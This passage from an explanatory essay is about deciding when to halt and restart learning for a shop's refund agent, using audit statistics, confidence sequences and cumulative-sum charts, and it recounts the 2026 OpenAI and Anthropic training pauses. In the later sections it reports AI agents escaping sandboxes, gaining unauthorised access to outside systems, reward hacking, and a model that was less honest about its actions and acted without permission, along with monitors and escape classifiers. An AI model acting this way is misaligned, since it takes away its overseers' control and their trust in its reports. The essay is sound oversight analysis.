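which is about 10.2%. The lower end is about 3.5%. The shop's rule is to stop updating unless the audit shows the share to be below 10%, so updating stops.

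The decision is close. With 11 failures, the interval would end at 9.6% and learning would continue. Learning would also continue under the simplest textbook formula, which uses the standard error at the observed 6% and gives an interval ending at 9.3%. The shop therefore has to choose the formula before it sees the count.

The opposite rule, which stops learning only when the share is shown to be above 10%, would let learning continue with up to 28 failures in 200. When there is too little evidence to show whether the share is above or below 10%, this rule lets the agent keep changing, while the first rule keeps it as it is.

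The strict rule needs a large audit to work well. If 6% of the conversations marked "solved" are actually failures, an audit of 200 still stops learning 54% of the time, while an audit of 800 does so about 1% of the time. In the shop's ordinary week, the share is 7.9% (600 of 7,600). At that rate, an audit of 200 would stop learning 87% of the time, and the shop would need to audit about 2,000 conversations to have a 90% chance of passing. The shop might do better to find a more accurate signal.

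The 10% limit is the shop's own choice. Kongsilp's simulations linked a larger share of failed lessons to lower final scores, but they used small, fragile agents and don't provide a safe limit for a large one. The shop also has to sample rare categories separately. If 2% of the accepted conversations are about parcel lockers, an audit of 200 will include only about four of them.

### Checking every week

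A test at the 5% significance level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the shop runs it once. Suppose the true share of failures stays at an acceptable 6%, and every week the shop tests whether the share in all the audits so far differs from 6%. After 20 weeks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 25%.

If each test used only new data, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 tests would be 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. It is lower here because the tests share most of their data. With equal weekly samples, the correlation between the test statistics in week j and a later week k is √(j/k). The statistics for weeks 19 and 20 therefore have a correlation of 0.97, so the week 20 test adds little new chance of error. The chance still grows with more tests, reaching about 37% after 100, and a shop that never stopped testing would eventually get a false alarm.

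A confidence sequence allows for repeated checks. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one planned check. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, so the shop can check as often as it likes and stop at any point. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2021) gives general methods for building them.

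For audits with a yes-or-no result, a simple version keeps every share p for which

P(x failures in n audits | p) > 0.05/(n + 1).

If every share from 0 to 1 were equally likely beforehand, each count from 0 to n would have probability 1/(n + 1). Dividing this by the probability of the actual count under the true share gives a ratio that averages 1 at every check. The formula excludes the true share only when this ratio reaches 20, and Ville's inequality implies that the chance of this ever happening is at most 5%.

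The tradeoff is that the intervals are wider than for a single planned check. After 12 failures in 200 audits, the sequence's interval is about 1.8% to 13.7%. If the observed failure rate stayed at 6%, the upper end would fall below 10% after about 660 audits, compared with about 220 for a single planned check.

Because this sequence pools all the audits, it reacts slowly when the agent gets worse. After 8,000 audits at 6%, a week at 12% would raise the pooled share only to 6.15%. The cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, is designed to detect this kind of change. If xₜ is the number of failures among week t's 200 audits, the shop calculates

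Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 15)

and stops updating when S reaches 10. The 15 lies halfway between the 12 failures expected at a 6% share and the 18 expected at 9%. In good weeks the sum falls back towards zero, so old successes can't hide a new problem.

Suppose the weekly failure counts are 12, 17, 18, 16, 18 and 17. The sum goes 0, 2, 5, 6, 9, 11, and the chart triggers a halt to updates in the sixth week. A 5% significance test applied to each week separately would not have flagged any of them, because it requires at least 19 failures. If the failure share stays at 6%, the chart's false alarms are at least 80 weeks apart on average. If the share jumps to 9%, the chart takes about four weeks to detect the change.

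The shop could use both methods by requiring a strict audit of 800 conversations before learning starts, then auditing 200 a week and using the chart to decide whether learning may continue. But it also has to count false alarms across all its criteria, because seven independent criteria that each give one every 80 weeks would together give one about every 11 weeks.

### False alarms and late ones

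If a false alarm delays a 0.1-point improvement in the success rate by a week, the shop resolves about 10 fewer conversations. If a misleading signal lowers the true success rate by another half a point each week, the shop resolves 50 fewer in the first week, 100 fewer in the second and 500 fewer in total over four weeks. On these figures, the shop should accept many false alarms if they only pause the agent's updates. Taking the agent out of service sends 10,000 conversations a week to the clerks, so the shop needs stronger evidence before doing that, unless money is going to the wrong people and the shop can't get it back.

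Stopping takes longer than you would expect from the chart alone, because the bank's five-day delay and the clerks' audits come first. At Cursor's pace, four weeks would cover about 134 updates. Westover makes a similar argument about frontier AI in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026). He compares some safety plans to braking only near the edge of a cliff, when the brakes may work more slowly than the driver expects. For the refund agent, this means setting the limit well below the failure share that would do serious damage, or updating slowly enough for the audits to keep up.

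People can also delay the response to an alarm by dismissing it. Anthropic used automated monitors to flag faulty training environments, but found that human reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed the flags as false positives. Flawed environments then stayed in training longer than they should have, and the company is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

OpenAI's monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). If the teams can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

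### The 2026 training pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused reinforcement learning in 2026 after their agents took unauthorised actions, not in response to bad user feedback. Fortune (2026) reports that both companies pointed to their own reinforcement learning environments as a source of the problem.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | What allowed it to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest run for longer | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
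| Anthropic, summer | Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems | Higher-risk training environments, for several weeks | A classifier against escapes; manual review for some environments |
| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error | Training and internal use of frontier models, for 11 days | Repairs, and no internet access |

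A second reason for OpenAI's first pause was early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI also stopped research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which could restart. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the largest run restarted on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, while some smaller experiments stayed on hold.

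Anthropic's incidents happened during cybersecurity evaluations in which the models were deliberately run without their usual safeguards. The company also paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. By 31 August most of its reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still paused until they could be manually reviewed, and others until a better classifier was ready. The shop could follow this example and resume in stages, letting the agent learn from exchanges again before it learns from payments.

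In April, before these incidents, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It found problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks in over 10% of the environments in use, and each had to pass a new review before returning to training. This resembles discarding bad batches until their source is fixed. The freeze and reviews did not prevent the later incidents, and Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

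During its second pause, which ended on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents succeeded in some cases, even reaching the live internet, and that OpenAI repaired the flaws they had used. Trying to reproduce the failure gives better evidence for resuming than waiting for a week without incidents. But outsiders may not be able to confirm a company's repairs. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they say they haven't verified OpenAI's reported fixes to its production safeguards.

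Also in September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that in tests the model was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and sometimes acted without asking permission. OpenAI hopes to train the same base model again, which is close to resuming learning from an earlier version.

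By November, OpenAI required a safety review before moving a model from research to internal use or from internal use to release, and it trained frontier models without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. Anthropic said this decision was independent of any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

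### Who may stop learning, and who may restart it

Somebody has to be able to act on a warning. OpenAI's testers had doubts about GPT-4o but couldn't act on them. The company has since proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* sets a long-term goal of producing safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that it will be hard to make these arguments as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation.

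*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, describes the proposed review. A colleague looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The company must also have a plan for pausing every affected run if a new discovery undermines the safety case.

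Giving each reviewer a veto makes it easy to stop and hard to continue, which suits a decision where stopping too late does more harm than stopping unnecessarily. But all the reviewers named in the article work for the company and share its interest in releasing models. Westover also expects safety cases to rest on unprincipled judgement, because nobody yet knows how to make a convincing one for a model capable enough to be dangerous. The shop's criteria are easier to defend because a clerk can check whether a refund arrived.

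Software should stop the refund agent's updates as soon as a stopping criterion is met. Any clerk on duty should be able to stop payments. Restarting should need the agreement of someone whose work isn't judged by the agent's click rate, such as the head of accounts. The shop should also practise stopping the agent and finding payments already on their way.

Before learning resumes, the shop should meet these conditions:

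1. The team has identified which data or reward rule caused the fault, and has removed or corrected it.
2. The fault doesn't return when the repaired system handles the recorded cases again.
3. A new audit passes, using fresh conversations and a sample size fixed in advance.
4. Training restarts from a version made before the fault, and the new candidate goes through the staged release again.

OpenAI used the second of these checks on a monitoring system for agents that work for long periods. It replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. This kind of replay covers only known faults. OpenAI reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and that it judged all the missed ones to be low in severity.

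The third condition prevents the shop from repeating an audit until it passes. If 10% of the accepted conversations are failures, one audit of 200 has about a 2% chance of passing, but ten fresh audits have a 16% chance of producing at least one pass. A better result will also tend to follow a halt caused by bad luck, even if nobody has repaired anything. If the team can't find a cause, the alarm may have been false, and a single audit of 800 conversations is a fairer test of that than several small ones.
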